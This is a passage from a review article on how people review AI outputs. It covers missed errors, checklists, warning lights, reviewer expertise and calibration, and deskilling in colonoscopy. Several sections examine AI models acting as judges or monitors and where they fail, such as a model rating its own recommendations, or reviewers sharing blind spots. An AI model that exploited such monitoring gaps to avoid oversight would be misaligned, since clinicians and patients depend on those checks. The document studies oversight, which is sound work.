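| Error in a machine translation | The original text | 54% and 72% | Not measured |
| Invented treatment in a discharge note | The facts of the visit | 5 of 6 notes | Not measured |

The reviewers in every row had source material to check the output against, so access to it can't by itself explain the differences. Whether the source contains the answer seems to matter more. A reviewer can check whether someone applied a splint, and a translator can compare two sentences. But to check the category assigned to a mammogram, or a diagnosis based on a message describing a sick child, the reviewer has to make much the same judgement that the AI made. Sánchez offers a similar explanation, which he describes as an untested hypothesis, for why AI helps physicians to spot polyps but not to reason through a diagnosis.

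An error's plausibility probably matters too, because a reviewer needs a reason to check the source. The false aneurysms were on features that resemble aneurysms, and a stomach bug is a sensible first guess for a vomiting child. An invented splint is plausible only to someone who has read the note without knowing what happened to the patient, so plausibility is hard to separate from the reviewer's knowledge of the case.

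These comparisons are only suggestive, since the studies differ in their reviewers, their tasks and how often errors appeared. No study tested the same reviewers on the same errors with and without the source, or planted equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors of the same kind. The discharge-note figure also covers only one fabrication.

Omissions are especially hard to catch because they leave nothing in the output to check. To notice an unmarked cancer or a missing warning to take a child to hospital, reviewers have to examine the source and work out for themselves what the output should include.

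## Does structured scoring help reviewers of AI outputs?

Structured scoring might help reviewers notice what a draft leaves out, because it would give them a list of things to look for. In prediction, formulas usually match or beat holistic judgement, largely because they treat similar cases alike, so structured scoring might bring a similar gain when experts judge AI outputs.

Structured scoring could help reviewers agree with one another more often, or be right more often. Many studies measure only agreement, which is easier because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But two reviewers who approve every draft without reading it will always agree and catch no errors. Disagreement is more informative, because when two reviewers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of drafts, their average error rate must be at least 10%.

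### Rating the parts and combining them

The closest precedent is Dana and Thomas (2006), *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*. They argue that clinicians supply information that tables of past frequencies can't capture, but that a mechanical rule should still make the final decision. In their first study, models built only from clinicians' speculations predicted well compared with regression models. In the second, holistic predictions were less accurate than smaller judgements combined mechanically, without the judge's input.

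Adding up points is a poor way to decide whether a draft is safe to send. A wrong dose in a discharge summary makes the summary wrong, however much else is right. In prediction, by contrast, other signs can outweigh a past conviction, which only suggests that someone may reoffend. Crude weights also work well in prediction because the cues are correlated, and there is little reason to expect the same of a wrong dose and a missing appointment.

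Research on machine translation suggests that adding an overall judgement can improve on structured scoring alone. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), people marked the errors in a translation, rated how serious each one was and then gave the whole translation a score. They agreed with each other more than people using an older method that also requires classifying each error by type, and they worked 32% faster. But scores calculated from the marked errors alone were worse than those that also used people's overall ratings. Marking the errors seems to have prepared people to make the overall judgement.

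### Two physicians and 20 discharge summaries

Structured scoring can easily look better than it is, as an invented example shows. Two physicians check the same 20 AI-drafted discharge summaries against the patients' records. For each summary, they answer five yes-or-no questions based on the error categories in *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, and then give an overall score from 1 to 5.

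| Check | Both yes | Both no | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis matches the record | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| The drugs and doses match the record | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Every treatment mentioned is in the record | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All follow-up appointments are included | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| The patient could follow the instructions | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The physicians agree on 86 of the 100 answers, but they give the same overall score to only eight of the 20 drafts. However, a random guess has a 50% chance of matching a yes-or-no answer and only a 20% chance of matching a five-point score. Suppose a score of 3 or more means the draft is fit to send, and the physicians fall on the same side of that line for 17 drafts. Their overall verdicts then agree 85% of the time, almost as often as their answers to the checks, so nearly all of the checks' apparent advantage came from having fewer possible answers.

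The physicians also agree much less on the last check, where each says yes to 12 drafts. Two people who each said yes to a random 60% of drafts would agree 52% of the time, so agreement of 60% is barely better than chance. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Here it is (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.17.

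One of the drafts lists a new anticonvulsant but doesn't explain why the patient is taking it or when to reduce the dose. Both physicians answer yes to all five questions because the drug and dose match the record. The draft scores five out of five with perfect agreement, even though the next doctor can't tell from it whether it is safe to stop the drug.

Something similar seems to have happened in practice. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a medical forum post by a rehabilitation clinician who received a well-written AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary listed the medications but didn't explain the anticonvulsant dose or state whether the patient had had a seizure. The clinician noticed because they needed the information to care for the patient, which is different from checking a draft against a list.

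The hospital could add a sixth question about the reason for each new drug. Reviewers would then catch the next error of the same kind, but a longer list also gives them more opportunities to reject a good draft.

### Agreement about AI answers

Studies find that people agree more when they judge smaller pieces of an output. In *LongEval* (2023), people rated how faithful long AI-generated summaries were to their sources. When they judged smaller units, such as single clauses, the standard deviation between their scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 in one comparison. Part of that drop may be due to averaging, because a score based on many small judgements varies less than one based on a single judgement, even if each small judgement is no more reliable.

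People and AI judges also agree more when they have fewer grades to choose from. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared their grades on reports written by AI research systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible grades per criterion and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity. But random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common grades and 0.33 with three, so chance agreement may explain much of the difference.

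The content of a criterion seems to matter more than its format. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people applied yes-or-no criteria to AI answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. They agreed on 94.5% of the judgements, with a kappa of 0.82. In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, three clinicians gave yes-or-no judgements on whether questions written by GPT-4o about laboratory tests were clinically valid. Two judged 98% and 100% of the questions valid, and the third 61%. "Clinically valid" is close to an overall verdict, and a yes-or-no format doesn't make it more precise.

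Physicians' judgements of health advice fall between these extremes. HealthBench, a test set for medical AI published in 2025, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI response met a particular criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, most of which had only two graders. Since 77% of the judgements were "met", two physicians answering at random at that rate would have split about 35% of the time, which gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

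Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Matching physicians to cases in their own specialty made no detectable difference, although the researchers had to guess the specialties from the cases each physician had graded.

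Missing information seems to be one cause of disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases without any uncertainty and 13.4% of cases in which medicine had no clear answer. This suggests that reviewers may benefit more from a fuller record than from a better scoring form. But gaps in the information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so it is also unclear how many would have disagreed with their own earlier grades.

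Some studies find good agreement on broad ratings, so splitting a judgement into parts is not always necessary for agreement, and it doesn't always help. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human graders of student answers agreed more about overall performance than about individual criteria. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only five of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, two specialists used rating scales to judge 180 AI answers about sexually transmitted infections and agreed well on all six dimensions, including safety and completeness.

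Agreement can also rise because reviewers search less carefully. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), people who saw errors already marked by an AI agreed with one another more than people who started from an unmarked translation. They mostly added no errors where the AI had marked none. The researchers take this as evidence that the AI had found most of the errors. But people may instead have searched less carefully there, as British mammogram readers may have done when the AI left a cancer unmarked. The agreement figures fit either explanation.

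### Reviews of scientific papers, item by item and as a whole

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected both item-by-item ratings and overall verdicts on the same AI outputs. Forty-five scientists assessed peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The journals' human reviewers wrote some of the reviews, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the others. The scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms, judging first whether each was correct, then whether it was significant, and finally whether its evidence was sufficient. They also compared the reviews as wholes.

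A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms. The pairs agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time and on evidence 88.0% of the time, but on significance, which had three levels, only 59.9%. Because most of the criticisms were correct, the pairs would often have agreed on correctness by chance, and the kappa for correctness was only 0.28. Agreement on which criticisms are wrong is more relevant to catching errors. If both scientists rejected about the same share of criticisms, they agreed on only about one in five of those that at least one of them considered wrong.

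GPT-5.2 compared better with human reviewers in the item ratings than in the overall verdicts. On average, 60.0% of its criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper. But when the scientists compared the reviews as a whole, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as that reviewer's in 48.6% of assessments.

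Kim and colleagues see the two results as consistent, since GPT-5.2 was the strongest of the three AI systems on both measures. Part of the gap may come from the number of criticisms, because the AI systems could make at most five per paper and the human reviewers had no limit. The best human reviewers' criticisms received 544 fully positive ratings in total, and GPT-5.2's received 259. A percentage doesn't reflect this difference, but a scientist comparing whole reviews might value the longer one.

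The formula could include the number of good criticisms. But the study can't show whether the item ratings or the overall verdicts were closer to the truth, because the scientists' opinions were the only reference standard. It also didn't measure how many of a paper's real flaws each reviewer found.

### Do checklists catch more errors?

Testing whether structured scoring makes reviewers more accurate requires giving them outputs with known errors, with and without a checklist. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) does this, but its reviewers are AI models. They judged AI-related texts either freely or with three, six or ten general checks. People had already labelled each text as sound or flawed. One set of texts consisted of summaries, and the other mainly tested whether AI responses were faithful to their source passages. The last row for each set gives d′, which measures how well a reviewer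 tells flawed texts from sound ones and is calculated from the two rates above it.

| | No checklist | 3 checks | 6 checks | 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed summaries caught | 76.0% | 77.4% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| Sound summaries rejected | 8.9% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 23.3% |
| d′ for summaries | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Flawed responses caught | 88.1% | 92.5% | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| Sound responses rejected | 19.4% | 22.5% | 44.4% | 58.8% |
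| d′ for responses | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Reviewers caught more errors with checklists, but mostly because they rejected more texts, whether or not the texts contained errors. With ten checks, they were worse at telling flawed texts from sound ones than with no checklist. Three checks may have helped slightly with the responses but didn't help with the summaries.

If a system produces 1,000 responses and 900 of them are sound, then at the rates in the table, a reviewer with ten checks would catch about seven more of the 100 flawed responses than one without a checklist. She would also reject about 355 more of the sound ones. If she has to investigate or rewrite every response she rejects, that work would take up most of her time.

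A long list of checks can reject many good drafts even when each check is nearly always right. If a draft has to pass every check, and each check wrongly fails 3% of good drafts independently of the others, a list of five rejects 14% of good drafts and a list of ten rejects 26%. The checks in the experiment were also too strict for some of the material. Answering a question from several passages requires combining them a little. The people who labelled the responses had accepted this, but the checks did not allow it.

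The instructions can change an AI reviewer's threshold even more than the number of checks does. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited notes by three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations. AI models decided which of the suspected errors were real. When the researchers changed only the instruction for that review, the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

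A checklist can also direct attention away from omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes AI reviewers of clinical notes as having "omission blindness". One of its prompts focuses on each thing in the note that is worded differently from the transcript. A reviewer who follows this prompt starts from the note, so she could easily overlook a symptom that the note never mentions. Starting from the transcript and checking the note for each important fact should catch more omissions.

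No one appears to have run the equivalent experiment with human reviewers. It would give the same experts comparable AI outputs to review freely and with a checklist, then count the errors they corrected and the correct passages they spoiled. Some of the planted errors would have to fall outside the checklist to test the checklist's main weakness. The results for AI models may not carry over to people, who get tired and skip things. A checklist could therefore help them more than it helps a model that processes the whole text every time. But they might also stop looking for errors after finishing the checklist.

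### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The reviewer can also record her own answer before she sees the AI's. A wrong suggestion then can't influence her first reading, and she can look again at the cases where the two answers differ. The hospital also gets a record of her unaided judgement, which several of the planted-error studies lacked.

There is little evidence on how well this works. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians using AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. Clinicians can therefore benefit from AI without seeing its answer first. To show that answering first helps them reject wrong advice, a trial would have to compare the two orders on cases where the AI is known to be wrong.

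Answering first could also make reviewers too attached to their own answers. In Berger and colleagues' data, advised people who disagreed with the AI accepted 34% of its right answers and rejected 80% of its wrong ones. With two possible answers and an AI that is right in half of the disagreements, people with these rates would get 57% of disagreements right, compared with 50% if they always followed the AI. If the AI were right in 80% of disagreements, they would get only 43% right, compared with 80% if they always followed it.

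The procedure suits short answers, such as a diagnosis or a mammogram category. For a discharge summary, the reviewer would have to write most of the document herself before seeing the AI's draft, which would then save her little time. She could instead first list the three or four facts the summary must contain. This might also help her notice omissions, but that is a guess because none of these studies tested it.

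### Colour-coded warnings

An institution can also give the reviewer a cue about which outputs to distrust. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had added serious errors to three of the six recommendations, as in the group's first planted-error trial.

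One group of physicians saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Both groups received the same recommendations, but the control group had no cues, so the difference in overall scores is good evidence that the cues as a package improved them. It doesn't show which cue was responsible. Because it measures overall scores rather than how often physicians caught faulty recommendations, some of the gain could have come from physicians trusting the sound recommendations more.

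The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences describes how the traffic light was meant to work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each give the recommendation a confidence score. The light would be red if the average score was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange otherwise. Few recommendations are likely to get 100% from all three models, so the useful signal was probably whether the light was red.

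One of the three raters was therefore the model whose recommendation it was rating. This may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had added the errors themselves. GPT-5.1 may be worse at detecting its own errors than inserted ones, since whatever led it to produce a wrong answer may also lead it to rate that answer highly. The trial could therefore overstate how well the cue would work on ChatGPT's own errors.

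Using models from different companies reduces this problem only if they make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that criticisms by two different AI systems matched about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI models looked for one planted bug in each of five short programs. In one program, Claude missed the bug in all five attempts, criticised something else and judged the code correct. With four models from three families, detection rates still ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the program and the model. These experiments are very small, but they show that repeating an AI review doesn't always produce an independent opinion.

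An inaccurate cue can leave reviewers worse off than no cue. Suppose a light turns red to flag recommendations that may be wrong, and physicians correct 50% of wrong recommendations without the light, 70% when it is red and 30% when it isn't. If the light turns red for 80 of 100 wrong recommendations, physicians correct 62. If it turns red for only 40, they correct 46, fewer than the 50 they would correct without it. At these invented rates, the light has to flag more than half of the errors to help. The threshold would be higher if it also counted the correct recommendations that physicians change because of a false red light.

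*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,285 exchanges between Mayo Clinic patients and an AI assistant from March to August 2026. Physicians classed 357 of the assistant's answers as wrong, and the AI judge passed 35 of these, or about 10%. It also rejected 50 of the 928 correct answers. The assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the judge had access to additional clinical guidance, which may be why it could find errors in the same model's answers.

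The physicians didn't see the judge's verdicts, so the study can't show how they would have treated the 35 wrong responses that the judge passed. A trial of cues could test this by reporting catch rates separately for errors with a red light and errors without one. If reviewers with cues caught fewer of the unflagged errors than reviewers without cues, they would be relying on the light instead of checking for themselves.

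## Reviewers' expertise and training

A reviewer who trusts a warning light instead of checking for herself may lack the time or knowledge to check. The knowledge she needs overlaps with what a physician needs at the bedside but differs partly because reviewers and physicians work from different evidence.

### At the bedside and at the screen

An emergency physician who sees a smoker with chest pain can watch him breathe, press on his chest and hear his wife's account. Someone who reviews an AI system's note about him has only the note and perhaps a transcript. In child welfare, a social worker who visits a family can see the state of the home, while a colleague who checks a risk score may have only a phone call and the county's records. Expertise can't recover a fact that was never recorded, although an expert is more likely to notice that it's missing and ask about it.

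The two jobs also give practice in different skills. A physician at the bedside practises asking questions and revising a diagnosis as the answers come in, while a reviewer practises reading, comparing a text with its source and deciding whether to step in.

A reviewer also gets poorer feedback, because she mostly learns about the errors she catches. If the system makes ten errors and she catches four but never hears about the other six, she will think it made only four and that she caught them all.

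A reviewer can draw on knowledge of the subject, of how the AI fails and of how reliable her own judgement is. Knowledge of medicine lets her see that pain brought on by climbing stairs doesn't fit heartburn. If she knows that the system tends to leave out things patients mention in passing, she knows which parts of the transcript to read. When she and the AI disagree, she has to judge which is more likely to be right.

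Suppose an AI system is right in 85% of cases and a reviewer working alone is right in 80%. If she believes she is right in 90%, she will keep her own answer whenever the two differ, and the AI will not improve her accuracy. If she knows her true accuracy, she can copy the AI and reach 85%. She can do better still if she knows which of her answers to trust. Say she feels sure in half the cases and is right in 95% of those, but in only 65% of the rest. If the AI is 85% accurate in both halves, she can keep her own answers when she feels sure, take the AI's when she doesn't, and be right 90% of the time.

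### Residents with right and wrong AI estimates

Reviewers who know the subject seem less likely to be misled by wrong outputs. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists overcame wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues found a similar difference between doctors only a few years apart in training (*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 2026).

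Researchers gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases, which ChatGPT-4 Turbo had written and two radiologists had checked. The cases were written reports without images, and each included an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a correct estimate and one with a wrong estimate. Every resident saw each case once, in a randomly chosen version, and overall half of the estimates were wrong.

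| | Early-stage residents (10) | Advanced residents (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right plan when the estimate was right | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| Chose the right plan when the estimate was wrong | 45.3% | 89.3% |
| Median confidence in right estimates (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |
| Median confidence in wrong estimates (1 to 5) | 3 | 1 |
| AI accuracy above which their review lowers accuracy | 67% | 91% |

If these rates held for other systems, early-stage residents would lower the accuracy of any system that was right more than two-thirds of the time. Advanced residents could improve systems that were right up to about 91% of the time. The rates would probably change if fewer of the estimates were wrong.

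The early-stage residents trusted the AI's wrong estimates less than its right ones, but they often followed the wrong ones anyway. Even when residents put a case with a wrong estimate in the right BI-RADS category, they chose a plan that followed the AI's error 19.4% of the time.

The random allocation makes it likely that the wrong estimates caused the early-stage residents' fall from 77% to 45%. The advanced residents had all spent more years in training and completed a breast-imaging rotation, so it is less clear what protected them. Nobody worked without an AI estimate, so the study can't rule out that the early-stage residents would have got many of the same cases wrong alone. The exact percentages deserve little weight because each group had only ten people, the cases were written, and the reference standard was two radiologists' opinion.

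### Which radiologists gain from AI

An expert may lose less accuracy than a junior colleague when the AI is wrong, but she also has less to gain when it is right. She can therefore be more accurate with AI than the junior colleague even if the AI helps her less. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), which pools studies of fracture diagnosis, found that junior doctors with AI did worse than senior doctors with AI once the analysis adjusted for the type of scan. That comparison doesn't show which group the AI helped more.

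Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to identify who benefited most from AI among 140 of the radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without CheXpert's predictions. They measured error as the distance, on a 0–100 scale, between a radiologist's probability estimate and the expert panel's. The AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from increasing their error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4 points.

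The researchers had survey answers from 136 of these radiologists. When they split them by how much each had gained, the upper half had improved by 0.47 points and the lower half had got worse by 0.36. They then used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to predict who would gain. The radiologists with higher predicted gains improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09, so the predictions did not identify who would benefit. Radiologists did gain more where the AI's predictions were closer to the panel's.

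Yu and colleagues also found that radiologists' accuracy without AI didn't reliably predict how much they gained from it. They measured unaided accuracy on one set of patients and the gain on another, so that regression to the mean wouldn't distort the result. Suppose two equally good radiologists happen to score 86% and 94% on a set of X-rays without AI, and both score 90% on the same X-rays with it. The AI would seem to have helped the first and harmed the second, although only their luck changed. When the researchers used the same patients for both measurements, a strong but false link appeared.

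In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) revisited the experiment with all 227 radiologists and added a measure of calibration. He counted a radiologist as right about a finding if her probability estimate and the panel's were on the same side of 50%. His calibration score is the gap between her average confidence and her accuracy without AI, so a radiologist who is 95% confident on average and 90% accurate has a gap of five points. Like Yu and colleagues, he kept the patients used to measure these traits separate from the patient used to measure the gain.

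Average accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with AI. Agarwal and colleagues found no average improvement in the same experiment, but they measured how far each probability was from the panel's answer. Some of the gain Martin found could come from reviewing the same cases twice, because 35 of the radiologists saw the AI's predictions only on their second review.

Among radiologists with similar calibration, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation below average gained 0.69 points more than those of average accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more. When Martin left calibration out, the link with accuracy was half as strong and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). This implies that more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, so each link looks weaker when the other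 factor is left out.

By these figures, a radiologist one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above average in calibration would gain about 1.7 points. One with the opposite profile would lose about 0.7. Few radiologists will fit either description if more accurate radiologists are usually better calibrated.

Martin's result matches that of an earlier experiment with lay people, which he co-authored. Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked people recruited online to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Those who were less accurate on their own gained more from AI, and among equally accurate people, those who were better calibrated gained more. The pattern holds for both strangers' ages and chest X-rays, which is encouraging.

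Both findings are associations, though. No one tested whether improving radiologists' calibration makes them gain more from AI, and well-calibrated people may just be more careful. The link between calibration and gains from AI was positive across Martin's checks, but in several of them it could be due to chance, including when the radiologists had the patient's clinical history.

The calibration score is also crude, because a radiologist who is overconfident about hard cases and underconfident about easy ones can have a gap of zero. The score therefore doesn't measure whether she knows which of her answers to trust, and that knowledge added the last five points in the example of the 80% accurate reviewer. Martin also tried a finer measure, which compares confidence with accuracy at ten levels of confidence, but its link with the gain was weaker and not statistically significant.

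### Feedback and courses

If calibration does help, reviewers might learn it by finding out when they and the AI were right. But participants received feedback on results in only ten of the 74 papers covered by *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In a typical study, they had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no such feedback.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. People working with AI scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone when they got explanations but no feedback. When they got both, they scored 0.30 above it, though the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations. This may be because explanations can sound convincing even when they are wrong, and people need to see results to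 learn which ones to believe.

None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so these findings are associations too. Hospitals would also find it hard to show reviewers the correct answer after every case, as in these experiments. They could have a second expert check a sample of outputs against the record and send the results to the reviewer. The sample would need to include outputs the reviewer approved, because those contain the errors the reviewer missed.

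Courses are the more common approach. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) recommends teaching doctors how developers design and test AI systems, and giving doctors a way to report the systems' errors. This should help doctors understand how the AI fails, but there is little evidence that it improves review. Planted errors misled physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial, all of whom had taken a course on AI, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Yu and colleagues' radiologists had also all received an introduction to the AI, with examples of its predictions.

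None of these studies compared trained with untrained reviewers. A trial could do so by giving the course to half of a group of physicians and then testing everyone on the same outputs, some of them wrong. It would need to report the false-change rate as well as the catch rate, since a course that only made physicians more suspicious would raise both.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Knowing how accurate an AI system is can also make people pay less attention. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an undated working paper by Dell'Acqua, begins with a model in which inattention is a reasonable choice. Suppose a correct decision is worth $1 to a recruiter, and checking an application carefully always reveals the right answer but takes effort she values at 10 cents. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, checking is worth 25 cents on average, so she checks. If it is wrong 5% of the time, checking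 is worth only 5 cents, so she accepts the AI's answer. She therefore makes fewer correct decisions with the better AI (95%) than with the worse one (100%).

Real recruiters don't always find the right answer when they try, so Dell'Acqua tested the idea in an experiment. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants had enough mathematical ability to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, which gave him a reliable reference standard. Some recruiters had no AI, and others received AI recommendations that were 75%, 85% or 100% accurate. The two imperfect algorithms came from software engineers who had taken part in an earlier experiment.

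The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They first judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right. They then judged the remaining 32 without feedback. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent less time on each application and followed the AI's recommendations more often than those whose AI was 75% accurate.

Recruiters with the better AI were also less accurate than those with the worse one, but this result depends on the measure. The group with the worse AI did clearly better on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. When Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong decisions, the difference pointed the same way but could have been due to chance. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from more appropriate confidence rather than more correct decisions. On average, recruiters did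 better with either AI than with none, so the experiment gives no reason to work without one. It suggests that making an AI ten percentage points more accurate can fail to improve the final decisions.

Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. They did better than less experienced recruiters with the 75% accurate AI, but worse with the 85% accurate and perfect ones. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters being more willing to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong but does harm when it is rarely wrong. However, recruiters described their own experience, and each group had about 40 people after he excluded 19 who failed an attention check.

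The practice rounds and the stated accuracy gave these recruiters a good idea of how often the AI was wrong, but to use that knowledge well, they also needed to know which applications it got wrong. A physician who knows only that 5% of an AI system's notes contain an error has little idea which ones to check. If she also knows that most of the errors are in notes for patients who take many drugs, she can check those notes carefully and skim the rest.

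### How reviewers change with repeated use

Over a year of working with an AI system, a reviewer may learn its weaknesses, come to accept whatever it produces, or start ignoring it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate these changes.

 An invented example shows how they work. Suppose physicians with four different histories all diagnose similar patients on the same day.

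| History | Accuracy today |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 80% |
| Has the AI today for the first time | 86% |
| Has had the AI for a year and has it today | 83% |
| Has had the AI for a year but not today | 76% |

The immediate effect is the difference the AI makes on first use, here a gain of six points (86 − 80). The habituation effect is the difference a year of use makes to someone who still has the AI, here a loss of three points (83 − 86). Together they give the global effect, a gain of three points over never having had the AI. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it, here a loss of four points (76 − 80). "Deskilling" usually means a negative skilling effect.

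A hospital that measured the AI's value by switching it off for a day could overstate that value. Accuracy would drop seven points, from 83% to 76%, but the hospital is only three points better off than if it had never bought the system.

The training that would help may also depend on how the AI's effect changes with use. If the AI does harm at first but people improve with use, Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic practice before anyone uses it on patients. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, they suggest regular refresher training, or showing recommendations only where they are most likely to help. The benefit can fade because people start accepting every recommendation or because they start ignoring them all, so someone would have to interview them to choose the right training.

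Most trials of algorithm-assisted decisions can't estimate how the effect of assistance changes with repeated use or whether it persists after the algorithm is gone. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 such trials published from January 2023 to June 2026, and only 51 addressed either question. The median participant made 28 decisions, which a busy reviewer might do in a morning. These counts are approximate because an AI tool searched for and screened the trials and extracted the data, which a single researcher then corrected.

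Wang and Baiocchi propose trials in which some people always have the AI, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose access to it at random times. Such a trial needs many participants. The paper's definitions assume an algorithm that stays the same and gives a single recommendation, so they don't cover most uses of language models.

### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps. Software marks possible polyps on the screen, but the doctor still needs the skill to find any that it misses. A common measure of that skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous.

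Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall of six percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after statistical adjustment.

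The examinations were not randomly assigned, so the season, a wider trend or a change in the patients could have contributed to the finding. For example, if endoscopists used the AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer to find. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026), a commentary, urges caution about the finding but accepts that AI may change how endoscopists behave. *Ethical and Legal Implications* describes the finding as possible dependence on the software and notes that a change in focus or gaze might be responsible. If endoscopists had got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, they might recover quickly once they knew no marks were coming.

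*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in Norway and didn't find it. From November 2021 to June 2025, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with the AI system GI Genius, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

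| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it, but they seem to have kept almost none of the gain afterwards. The apparent 4.4-point improvement in the last phase almost disappeared once the analysis took account of who did each examination. Three of the seven endoscopists did no more than 25 examinations each in that phase, and all three had found fewer polyps than average before they had the AI, so the results gave more weight to colleagues who had found more polyps from the start.

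But the Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. Its uncertainty range for experienced endoscopists runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, which overlaps with the range for the Polish fall. The Norwegian endoscopists had also stopped using the AI altogether, while the Polish ones worked without it during a period when their centres routinely used it.

Neither study measured the skilling effect as Wang and Baiocchi define it, because both compared endoscopists with their own earlier performance rather than with a group who never used AI. Experienced endoscopists might have got worse for reasons unrelated to AI, and inexperienced ones might have improved more without it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without the software, then have both groups examine similar patients without it.

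## Workload, time and the rarity of errors

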